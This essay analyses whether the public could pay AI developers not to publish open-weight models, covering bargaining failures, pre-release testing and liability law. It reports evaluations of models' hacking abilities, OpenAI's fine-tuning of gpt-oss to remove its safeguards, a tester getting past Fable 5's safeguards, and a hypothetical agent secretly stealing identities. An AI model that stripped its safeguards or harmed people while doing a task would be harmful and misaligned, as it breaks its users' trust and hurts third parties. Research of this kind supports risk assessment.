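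Agents don't remove the incentive to lie, either. A loyal agent whose owner would lose 2 from a release should understate that loss as much as it can when the owner has to pay, and overstate it as much as it can when the owner is due compensation. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information strategically to get better prices. An agent that always told the truth would solve the problem, but its owner would do better with a less honest one. People could also use agents to invent extra claimants. If each person receives 1.20 for consenting to a release, someone who creates a thousand false identities collects 1,200, so the system would need to reliably check that every claimant is a real and separate person.

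Free riding also remains a problem. In the example, a competent agent will calculate that its owner's 0.60 almost certainly makes no difference and advise against paying. It may do this more consistently than a person, since people sometimes contribute out of a sense of fairness. Owners could tell their agents to contribute if enough others do, and the agents could check such promises quickly. This would help people who want to cooperate, but everyone else could still tell their agents to stay out.

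### Rights, enforcement and catastrophe

Krier accepts that making bargaining easier does not settle who should start with which rights. A poor farmer who needs cash may sell the right to clean air cheaply, and people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier would start from existing law and let democratic politics change it. Where the law lets developers publish weights, the people at risk would start out having to pay developers not to.

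Agreements also need enforcement. Krier relies on reputation, automatic escrow accounts that hold the money until both sides have done what they promised, and ultimately courts. Another commenter at the Cosmos Institute worries that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system. If a developer breaks its promise and releases the weights, escrow can withhold payment but cannot undo the release.

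Krier would leave the worst risks to the state rather than to bargaining. Krier writes that someone who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with". The state would have to prevent such attacks and prohibit actions that create catastrophic risks, so a government would decide whether a developer may publish a model that makes a pandemic much easier to cause, whatever price the people at risk would accept. Krier thinks the same network of agents could help the government act faster, and it might also show officials how people weigh a model's benefits against its dangers.

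## Why paying developers not to release is hard

Suppose the public overcame these problems and a single buyer, such as a government fund, could pay developers on everyone's behalf. The buyer would still need every developer able to publish an equivalent model to withhold it, because one release makes the capability public.

### Every developer's consent

A buyer might need to stop ten developers from releasing similar models. Publishing would be worth 5 million to each developer, and the first release would cause 100 million of harm. The buyer could pay all ten their 5 million and still come out 50 million ahead. But once it has paid nine of them a total of 45 million, the tenth can demand almost 100 million, because the buyer cannot get the 45 million back and without the tenth signature has bought at most some delay.

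The buyer can protect itself by making every payment conditional on all ten developers signing. But each developer can then hold out for more, as each person at risk could when a release needed everyone's consent. If the buyer and the ten developers split the 50 million gain equally, the buyer keeps only about 4.5 million. A final offer of slightly more than 5 million each would work if the developers believed it was final, but they have little reason to, since a buyer facing 100 million of harm will be tempted to return with a better offer.

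### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that cares about the public might hold back a dangerous model without being paid, but it could also misjudge the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when each member of a well-meaning group can take a step alone, someone will take it too often. If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one publishes is:

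1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With three developers, it is about 27 percent.

In the model, each person's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16 percent chance of thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one person thinks so is about 50 percent in a group of four and 82 percent in a group of ten. The group acts too often, even though nobody in it is greedy or biased, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

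The 65 percent figure is probably too high for AI developers. They read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If all ten relied entirely on one test, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10 percent, the same as for a single developer.

Optimism also raises the payment needed to keep a developer from releasing its model. A developer that expects its model to benefit the world by 200 million may refuse any smaller payment, even if release would earn it only 5 million. The developer most likely to release a model when it shouldn't may therefore be the hardest to pay off.

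People who know about the curse can compensate by being more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if a step is as likely to be good as bad, and errors are as large as the real differences in value, two people should each act only when their estimate of its value exceeds 0.54, and four people only when it exceeds 1. A group can also vote. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of error and a release needs six votes, the chance that they wrongly approve it falls to about 1 in 6,800. A vote works only if the developers who are outvoted accept the result. It also leaves out the public and any company that stopped building such models because it thought them too dangerous.

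Scientists have managed this kind of restraint before. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines in February 1975. The mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, became public in the late 1970s, when staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced it together and published it. Four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Even if a buyer had paid all four to stay silent, they probably would not have thought to pay the magazine.

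*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues instead that acting alone is mostly good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that dissidents have often done good, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War against the likely wishes of most colleagues with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in societies that were otherwise too deferential. The paper's objection is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer that wrongly holds back a good model can still release it later.

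### A promise that has to last

A developer's promise not to release a model has to hold every day, because a single release can't be undone. Suppose each promise has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, because someone steals the weights, a new owner changes the policy, or the company breaks its word. One promise then has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, and the chance that ten all last that long is about 8 percent.

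A developer paid in full upfront has little reason to keep its word. It still has the weights, so it can publish them anyway or threaten to do so unless the buyer pays again. A court can award damages, but a bankrupt company may be unable to pay them. US law often lets a bankrupt company abandon a contract, leaving the other party with a claim for money. A bankrupt developer's weights may be among the most valuable assets its creditors can sell.

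Staged payments help if the developer always expects to gain more by waiting than by publishing. Suppose a release is worth 10 million today and loses half its value every six months as better models appear. The buyer could pay slightly more than 5 million after six months, 2.5 million after a year, 1.25 million after 18 months, and so on. Leaving interest aside, the total is only slightly more than 10 million, about what a single payment would have cost. But at every point the remaining payments are worth more than a release, so the developer has no reason to publish and cannot credibly threaten to.

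Staged payments fail if releasing the model suddenly becomes more valuable to the developer, for example because the company is running out of money and needs publicity to attract investors. They also do not deter a thief or a disgruntled employee, who would not receive the payments. The developer must also trust the buyer to keep paying, and a new government might stop. Staged payments therefore suit a financially sound developer with well-guarded weights and a model that will soon be out of date.

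### Payments that attract new developers

Paying people not to cause harm can also increase the total harm. In *The Theory of Environmental Policy*, William Baumol and Wallace Oates compared a tax on pollution with a subsidy for reducing it. Both give an existing factory the same reason to cut its emissions. But the subsidy makes the industry more profitable, so new factories open, and total pollution can rise even though each factory pollutes less.

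Something similar happened with carbon credits. Schneider and Kollmuss reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015 that Russian chemical plants that earned credits for destroying waste gases had begun to produce more of them.

Suppose training a certain model costs 8 million and publishing it would earn 5 million, so nobody would train it for profit. If a buyer pays developers 10 million each not to publish, however, a newcomer can make 2 million by training the model and taking the payment. If publication would cause 100 million in harm, the buyer can afford to pay at most ten developers.

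The buyer could remove the incentive by never paying more than the 5 million a release would earn, but developers who hold out push the price up. The buyer could also announce that it will pay only developers that existed before a certain date. But once a newcomer has a dangerous model, keeping to this rule would mean accepting 100 million of harm to save 10 million, so newcomers may expect the buyer to give in.

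The cost of training a leading model keeps most newcomers out, but some can start from weights that another company has published. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which raised the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits, from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so another company could try the same thing, though it would need considerable skill and computing power. Z.ai used so many practice tasks that its staff could not build them all and had AI agents build some.

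Money already draws companies into the field. Reflection AI, an American start-up that presents itself as an open rival to DeepSeek, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion, according to State of AI. Chinese cities compete to reward AI developers, and Beijing, for example, offers vouchers for computing power, according to an article in Lawfare. Because these investors and cities are paying for development, their spending is evidence that AI companies respond to money, but not of how many companies would form to collect payments for not releasing models.

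### Who could publish, and why they do

A buyer might need the consent of roughly ten companies. In August 2026, models from five of them were within three points of one another on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's best model scored 63, OpenAI's and xAI's scored 61, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 60. The others include Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and ByteDance. Several of these companies keep their best models closed, but each could change its policy. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

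Government-backed projects add to the number of developers that might have to be paid. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China, of which 43 have published their weights or announced that they will. At least 21 involve training a model from scratch. Most are far from the frontier, but Japan, India, Germany and South Korea have projects that aim for it. A government that builds a model to be independent of foreign suppliers may not accept payment to give up that independence.

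Money can make up for some of the benefits of publishing a model more easily than others. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company changed its mind about publishing after DeepSeek's R1 showed how famous an open model could make its developer. Li added that Americans would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to publish its models to enter the American market. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote Li and also describe a severe shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. A buyer could compensate a company for lost sales, or offer it computing power in exchange for not releasing a model, but would struggle to replace the trust and reputation the company gains by publishing.

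The Chinese government has its own reasons to support publication. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to published models, and that government offices, banks and the military can run the models offline on classified data. Chinese models also spread the country's technical standards abroad. Paying Moonshot would not compensate Beijing for losing these advantages. However, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing. A buyer might then deal with one Chinese seller instead of several, but the deal would be an agreement between states.

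Some companies have become more closed without being paid to. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". An internal review had found that the model's chemical and biological abilities, before safeguards, crossed Meta's threshold for high risk. Meta still publishes smaller models, such as Muse Glimmer. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about revenue from the hosted service.

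A buyer can avoid paying developers who already plan to keep their models closed only if it knows about those plans. A company that has decided not to release a model can claim that it was about to, and collect a payment for doing what it would have done anyway.

China may also be moving toward restricting open releases. In July, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options up to barring public release. Beijing drafted export controls in October, and *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treated them as a sign of a potential shift. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing was not stopping the releases but was making clear that it could. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks after the draft appeared.

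### Buying a delay

The case for payment is stronger if the buyer wants a delay rather than permanent restraint. Under the earlier assumption that a release worth 10 million loses half its value every six months, waiting two weeks costs the developer about 0.5 million and waiting three months costs 2.9 million. Few companies are near the frontier, and they release new models every few months, so the buyer would deal with the same ones repeatedly. If each deal earns a developer 1 million more than publishing would, and breaking a promise would earn it a one-time 3 million, the developer will keep its word as long as it expects more than three further deals.

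Developers have already accepted short delays. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and that its models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting that rule.

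Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights less than two weeks after unveiling the model. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in 2025. Gizmodo saw the delay as a sign of caution but also reported a rumour among developers that a technical fault had caused it.

These companies set their own delays, and there seems to be no public case of a developer accepting money to keep its weights private. Their choices suggest that a delay of a few weeks is short enough for a developer to accept for the sake of safety or its reputation. A buyer might be able to pay a developer to wait a few months, but only if no rival was about to release an equivalent model.

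GLM-5.3 came close to meeting that condition. Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, matched it in general ability but scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. Z.ai was therefore holding back an ability that no other leading open-weight model was known to have. A buyer in this situation needs an agreement with only one developer, at least until a rival catches up.

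## What the parties do not know about the risk

Even if one buyer spoke for the whole public and only one developer could release the model, the two might fail to agree because one knows something the other doesn't. The developer may know better how much it expects to earn from the release, and the public may know better how much it stands to lose. Whoever knows more has a reason to bluff, so some deals that would benefit both fail. If nobody knows how much harm the release would do, the two can still agree on a price, but it may be badly wrong, and they cannot correct it once the weights are released.

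### A developer that keeps its gain to itself

Suppose a release would cost the public 60. The developer knows what it would gain, but the public knows only that the gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The developer has the right to release, and the public makes it a single offer, *p*, to hold back. The developer accepts if its gain is below *p*, which has a probability of *p*/100. The public then pays *p* to avoid losing 60, so on average the offer is worth:

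(*p* / 100) × (60 − *p*)

| Offer | Chance that the developer accepts | Public's saving if it accepts | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 45 | 6.75 |
| 30 | 30% | 30 | 9 |
| 45 | 45% | 15 | 6.75 |
| 60 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The public's best offer is 30, which the developer accepts in 30 percent of cases. Restraint is worthwhile whenever the developer's gain is below 60, which is 60 percent of cases, so half the worthwhile deals fail. The public could secure all of them by offering 60, but it would then pay as much as it saved. A second, higher offer doesn't help much, because a developer that expects one will turn down the first.

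The deals that fail are the less valuable ones. If the public knew the developer's gain, bargaining would save the two sides 18 on average. Without that knowledge, bargaining with an offer of 30 saves them 13.5, a quarter less.

Without full information, the outcome also depends on who starts with the right. If the public can forbid the release, the best price for it to ask for its consent is 80, which the developer will pay in 20 percent of cases. The model is released 20 percent of the time when the public holds the right and 70 percent of the time when the developer does. With full information, it would be released 40 percent of the time under either rule. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, McKelvey and Page (2000) had pairs of people bargain in a laboratory. Private information made the results less efficient and more dependent on who started with the right,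 and many negotiations broke down.

Bargaining can also fail when only the public knows how much it would lose from a release. Suppose everyone knows that the developer would gain 40, but the public's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the developer names a single price for restraint, it will ask for 70. The public will pay that in 30 percent of cases, although restraint is again worthwhile in 60 percent. The public could argue for a lower price by proving that its defences are good, but attackers could use the same evidence to find gaps in them.

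If only one side has a secret, letting that side make the offer solves the problem. In the first example, a developer with a gain below 60 would demand slightly less than 60, the public would accept, and every worthwhile deal would succeed.

### Secrets on both sides

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when both sides have secrets, no rules of bargaining can produce a deal in exactly the cases where one is worthwhile. The theorem assumes one seller, one buyer and a single indivisible item, which here is the developer's restraint. Each side knows what the item is worth to itself and sees the other's value as a random draw, independent of its own, from anywhere within some range. The two ranges overlap, either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money.

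The reason is that each side must have an incentive to be honest about its gain or loss. Suppose the developer's gain and the public's loss are both spread evenly from 0 to 100, so perfect bargaining would save 16.7 on average. Rules that always secure the worthwhile deals must give each side the entire saving on average, or one of them would do better by bluffing. The two sides would then receive 33.3 in total, but the deals save only 16.7, so an outsider would have to supply the other 16.7.

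Without a subsidy, the best possible rules produce a deal only when the public's loss exceeds the developer's gain by at least 25. A simple procedure that achieves this has both sides write down a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the public's price is higher. A developer that would gain 40 asks for about 52, and a public that would lose 60 offers about 48, so they miss a deal that would have saved 20. The two sides reach a deal in 28 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent under perfect bargaining, but they get 84 percent of the possible saving.

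Private information also does limited damage in many other cases. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the parties can still get at least half of the possible saving when the seller's median value is below the buyer's. For a release, this condition holds when the developer's median gain is smaller than the public's median loss.

The theorem also has exceptions. If everyone knows that a release would cost the public at least 60 and earn the developer no more than 50, the ranges don't overlap, and a fixed price of 55 always works. Private information is therefore a smaller obstacle when everyone agrees that a model is very dangerous than when its benefits and harms are close. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another example, in which each side's value can be only one of two numbers and a fixed price works, but even a small chance of values in between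 brings the problem back.

Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, argued that the theorem matters only if efficient negotiation is likely, and that it may not be when people don't know one another's costs and benefits. A government can sometimes do better with a scheme that rewards honest reports. But the scheme may leave one side worse off than it would be with no deal, so the government may have to force that side to take part.

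Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, replied that monopoly power causes the problem and externalities play no special role. In Maskin's example, an apple grower wants a neighbour to keep more bees, which pollinate the orchard. The grower offers less than the bees are worth, for the same reason the public offers 30 instead of 60, and would do the same when buying any ordinary good from a single seller. With many growers and many beekeepers, nobody has enough power over the price to gain much by bluffing. But if nobody can control where the bees fly, the government must let beekeepers charge every grower who benefits, including those who signed no contract.

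Open-weight models fit Maskin's conditions poorly. Few developers can build a leading model, so each has considerable power over the price. Everyone also benefits from restraint whether or not they pay, so Maskin's solution would require making the whole public pay.

### What the developer knows about the danger

A developer may also know more than the public about how dangerous its model is. Suppose a release is worth 50 to the developer and will cause the public a loss of either 20 or 100, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The public expects a loss of 60, so it is willing to pay 55 for restraint, and the developer accepts in either case. Half the time, the public pays to stop a release that was worth more to the developer than the harm it would have caused. If the release is worth 70 to the developer, the public won't pay enough to stop it, and the developer releases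 the model even when the loss will be 100.

The public can't learn how large the risk is just by asking the developer. A developer that would be paid to withhold a model has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and one that needs permission to release a model has a reason to understate it.

When Moonshot AI reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, for example, outsiders could not test the earlier version, so they had to take the company's word for how much ability it had removed.

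### Evidence that arrives after the decision

When nobody knows how much harm an activity will cause, the people involved usually learn from experience. Suppose a factory gains 10 a year from a process whose smoke does 15 of harm, but the neighbour thinks the harm is only 6 and offers too little to stop it. After a year the neighbour discovers the mistake and offers 12, and the factory stops. Their combined loss from the mistake is 5. If the process were as permanent as a release and the same gains and harm continued for ten years, their combined loss would be 50.

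The best evidence about an open-weight model's harm comes from seeing which abilities people add to it, which crimes they commit with it and how well the victims' defences work. Most of this evidence appears only after the model is released, so delaying release helps only to the extent that tests or experience with a hosted service can reveal the danger beforehand.

Even some official tests come too late to help the developer decide whether to release a model. In July 2026, AISI planned to compare Kimi K3 with closed models on its usual hacking tests once the weights were public. Its results for K3.1 Pro also appeared about a month after that model's weights. Defenders could still use these results to prepare.

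### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a first assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They date the model's launch to 16 July.

They used two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is told about each flaw and gets credit for every stage it completes, from crashing the program to taking control of it. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 but never reached the final stage. The second test, which AISI had already used on GLM-5.2, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5.

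Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests they could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, while the estimates for other models drew on many more tasks. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a path that its builders had put there for an attacker to find. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

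A buyer could not have used these results to work out how much to pay a developer not to release the model. The expected harm also depends on how many people would use the model for attacks, how often they would succeed against real defences and how much damage each success would cause. If the number of attackers and their success rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the estimated harm could range from 6 million to 600 million. A developer that would gain 50 million from the release could use that range to justify either releasing the model or withholding it.

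The same results can also look reassuring or alarming. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, which suggests that its release would not make the most advanced attacks available to everyone. But it was more capable than any earlier open-weight model, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The Decoder wrote that the results would be cause for concern in real-world scenarios.

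### Simulating a malicious user

Testing a model as its developer built it does not show what someone else could turn it into. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate this by fine-tuning the larger version, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch.

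The altered model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. It became substantially better at biology, but it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The extra training barely improved its hacking, and it could not complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

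The team also explains that a real attacker might do better than it did, because its training material was limited and an attacker might build more elaborate software around the model. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, so they measured the risk only indirectly. However, the team did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

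A worst-case test also goes out of date, because it estimates only what an attacker could do at the time, and attackers can later combine the published weights with better tools, training data and methods. Its findings don't carry over to newer models, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

Few developers have reported such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published one before release. They add that researchers have no standard procedure for these tests, so a developer can make a model look safe with superficial safeguards. Most studies have focused on fine-tuning, but compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards. The results depend heavily on the details of the attack, so a model that withstands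 one may fail against a slightly different one.

OpenAI published its test only in outline and kept the altered weights private, because the details could have helped someone repeat the work. This was sensible, but outsiders cannot fully check a study that the developer ran on its own model. An independent tester with confidential access can partly solve this problem if the public trusts the tester.

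### Why disclosure does not settle disagreement

Suppose a developer discloses everything it knows. A test passes 95 percent of safe models and wrongly passes 30 percent of dangerous ones. If someone believes before the test that the model is dangerous with probability *p*, and the model passes, they should now believe it is dangerous with probability:

0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*))

Someone who first put the chance that the model is dangerous at 2 percent lowers it to 0.6 percent after seeing the result, and someone who started at 50 percent lowers it to 24 percent. If a dangerous model would do 1,000 of harm, the first person expects a loss of about 6 and the second a loss of 240. If the release is worth 50, the first thinks it should clearly go ahead and the second thinks it clearly should not, although both have seen the same result and reasoned correctly.

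The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same beliefs must reach the same conclusion if they reason correctly and each knows the other's conclusion. But people start with different beliefs about AI, and the field has no long record of accidents, like the one insurers have for house fires, to push them towards agreement. They can also disagree about how reliable the test is. If the more worried person thinks it misses 80 percent of dangerous models, a pass lowers their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 50 to 46 percent.

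The US government and Anthropic had this kind of dispute before the shutdown of June 2026. They agreed that a tester had got past Fable 5's safeguards but disagreed about how much danger this created.

The parties can sometimes reach a deal even when they disagree about the risk. If the public expects to lose 240 and the developer would gain 50, the public can pay the developer to hold back, even if the developer considers the model harmless. But if the public has the right to forbid the release, it will ask at least 240 for its consent, and the developer will not pay that much. If some members of the public expect to lose 240 and others expect to lose 6, the second group will refuse to pay anything near what the first would, and no test result will show that they are acting in bad faith.

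People who disagree about a risk can sometimes use the disagreement to reach a deal by making payment depend on what happens. A developer that sees a 0.6 percent chance of disaster should be willing to promise the public 1,000 if one occurs, since it expects the promise to cost only about 6. The public, which sees a 24 percent chance, would value the same promise at 240, enough to cover its expected loss. But the promise is worth that much only if the public can trace the harm to the model and the developer can pay. If the developer has only 100, the public should value its promise at no more than 24.

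## Liability, insurance and taxes on release

The law already makes people pay for some of the harm they do to strangers. Lawyers call such wrongs torts and call the duty to pay for them liability. Liability works like a developer's promise to compensate the public after a disaster, except that nobody has to negotiate it.

Suppose a release is worth 50 million to a developer and gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000. A private bargain would have to involve most of those people before the release. With liability, only the 100,000 or so who lose money need to act, and they can wait until it happens. The developer expects claims of 100 million, more than the release is worth, so it drops the plan without needing to know who the victims would be. Free riding and holdouts disappear, because victims claim only for their own losses and the developer needs nobody's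 consent. Children and people in other countries can have claims too.

Liability deters a harmful release only if victims can collect. Suing over a loss of 1,000 usually costs more than it brings in, unless many victims sue together. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses on average, the developer expects to pay 25 million of the 100 million in expected losses, so it releases the model.

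### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

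Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues for strict liability because courts usually judge care narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

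Suppose a release worth 50 million to the developer would cause 100 million in harm, and precautions costing 5 million would reduce the harm to 60 million. If courts look only at precautions, the developer takes them, releases the model and keeps 45 million, while the victims bear 60 million. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the 60 million, so it would not release the model.

Ramakrishnan thinks this underrates negligence. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could reason the same way about a model. A jury is also unlikely to sympathise with a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that nobody could have made it safe.

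Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because a developer would have to pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit. If a release is worth 50 million to the developer and 80 million to other people, and does 100 million of harm, society gains 30 million. A strictly liable developer would lose 50 million, so it would keep the model closed. In a negligence case, a court can take the 80 million into account. The objection is especially strong for open-weight models, since many people who benefit pay the developer nothing.

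Weil replies that the government should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop developers from removing useful abilities that might lead to claims. A single payment of 80 million on release would be enough for the decision to publish a finished model, but an official would have to estimate that figure before anyone had used the model.

A legislature could limit strict liability to a few exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line clearly. The ability to attack a power grid unaided seems to belong on the list, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software helps attackers and defenders alike. This overlap is a serious problem in computer security but a smaller one in biology, where publishing weights helps defenders less.

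### Giving a model away

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, sees no reason to exempt developers from a duty of reasonable care because they give their models away. Some supporters of open models assume that these developers cannot be liable for what their software does. Choi traces this assumption to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. Courts have largely abandoned the doctrine, and a free hospital must treat its patients with reasonable care despite the good it does. Choi's argument does not imply that a developer should pay for every harm that follows from a release.

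The licence doesn't settle who is liable either. The MIT licence disclaims all liability. That may bind a company that downloads the model, but the victim of a criminal who uses the model to empty bank accounts never agreed to the licence.

Giving a model away can still matter under product liability law, which sometimes makes sellers pay without proof of carelessness but covers only commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its other services might fall under it, but one with no commercial motive almost certainly would not. Negligence law applies to both kinds of company.

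### Tracing harm to a developer

When an attacker runs downloaded weights, nobody else keeps a log, so the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore make the more dangerous kind of release less expensive for the developer. Suppose a hosted version of a model would cause 20 million in harm and victims could trace 80 percent of it, while an open-weight version would cause 100 million in harm and victims could trace 10 percent. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay 16 million if it hosted the model but only 10 million if it published the weights.

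Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule, the developer also has to worry that a court will find the riskier kind of release careless. Courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is obvious. But a victim who can't tell which model was involved doesn't know whom to sue.

Courts have sometimes held manufacturers liable for harm that could not be traced to any one of them. The drug DES, which doctors gave to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters, who often could not find out which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's supreme court let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. A court could divide the cost of an attack among developers of open-weight models in the same way when the model used is unknown, but DES pills were nearly identical, whereas models differ greatly in what they can do. Market share would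 also be hard to estimate, because download counts are a poor measure of use, and careful developers would have to pay for harm done with careless developers' models.

### Modifiers, criminals and foreign publishers

Even when victims can identify the model, someone other than the developer may have changed it. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a wrong diagnosis harms a patient. The university should pay, and the original developer should be liable only if it had reason to distrust the university. A developer that publishes weights doesn't choose who modifies them, but it knows some people will remove the safeguards, and a court could reasonably expect it to have planned for that.

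Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which everyone who used or modified a model is innocent. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort for a person, and that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The bill would help with accidents involving open-weight models, but it would not make the developer pay when someone deliberately turns a model into a weapon.

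Courts hesitate to make one person pay for another's crime. A car dealer, for example, doesn't have to check that each customer has a driving licence. Ramakrishnan thinks almost no court would blame a developer whose model taught a beginner to program well enough to rob a digital wallet. But Florida's supreme court held in 2008 that a laboratory handling anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people. How far a developer's duty should extend between these two cases is unsettled. Ramakrishnan rejects a complete exemption for misuse but doesn't propose an exact limit.

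A judgment is also worth little if the victim can't collect it. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese courts have enforced only a few American judgments. An American victim might be able to seize any property the developer has in the United States. A hobbyist who publishes a dangerous modified version may have no property worth seizing. Strict rules for domestic developers alone could therefore drive some users towards foreign models without protecting the people those models harm.

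### When a firm cannot pay

Suppose a firm worth 10 billion plans a release that has a 1 percent chance of doing 1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 10 billion. But the firm can lose at most the 10 billion it has, so it expects to pay only 1 percent of that, or 0.1 billion. It will go ahead if the release is worth more than 0.1 billion to it.

Liability also gives such a firm little reason to be careful. Halving the risk would save society 5 billion on average, but the firm only 50 million. Reducing the possible harm from 1 trillion to 100 billion would save the firm nothing, since either amount would bankrupt it. Economists call such firms judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that they take too little care and engage in too much dangerous activity. They also have little reason to buy insurance, which would mostly pay for losses they could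 otherwise leave to their victims.

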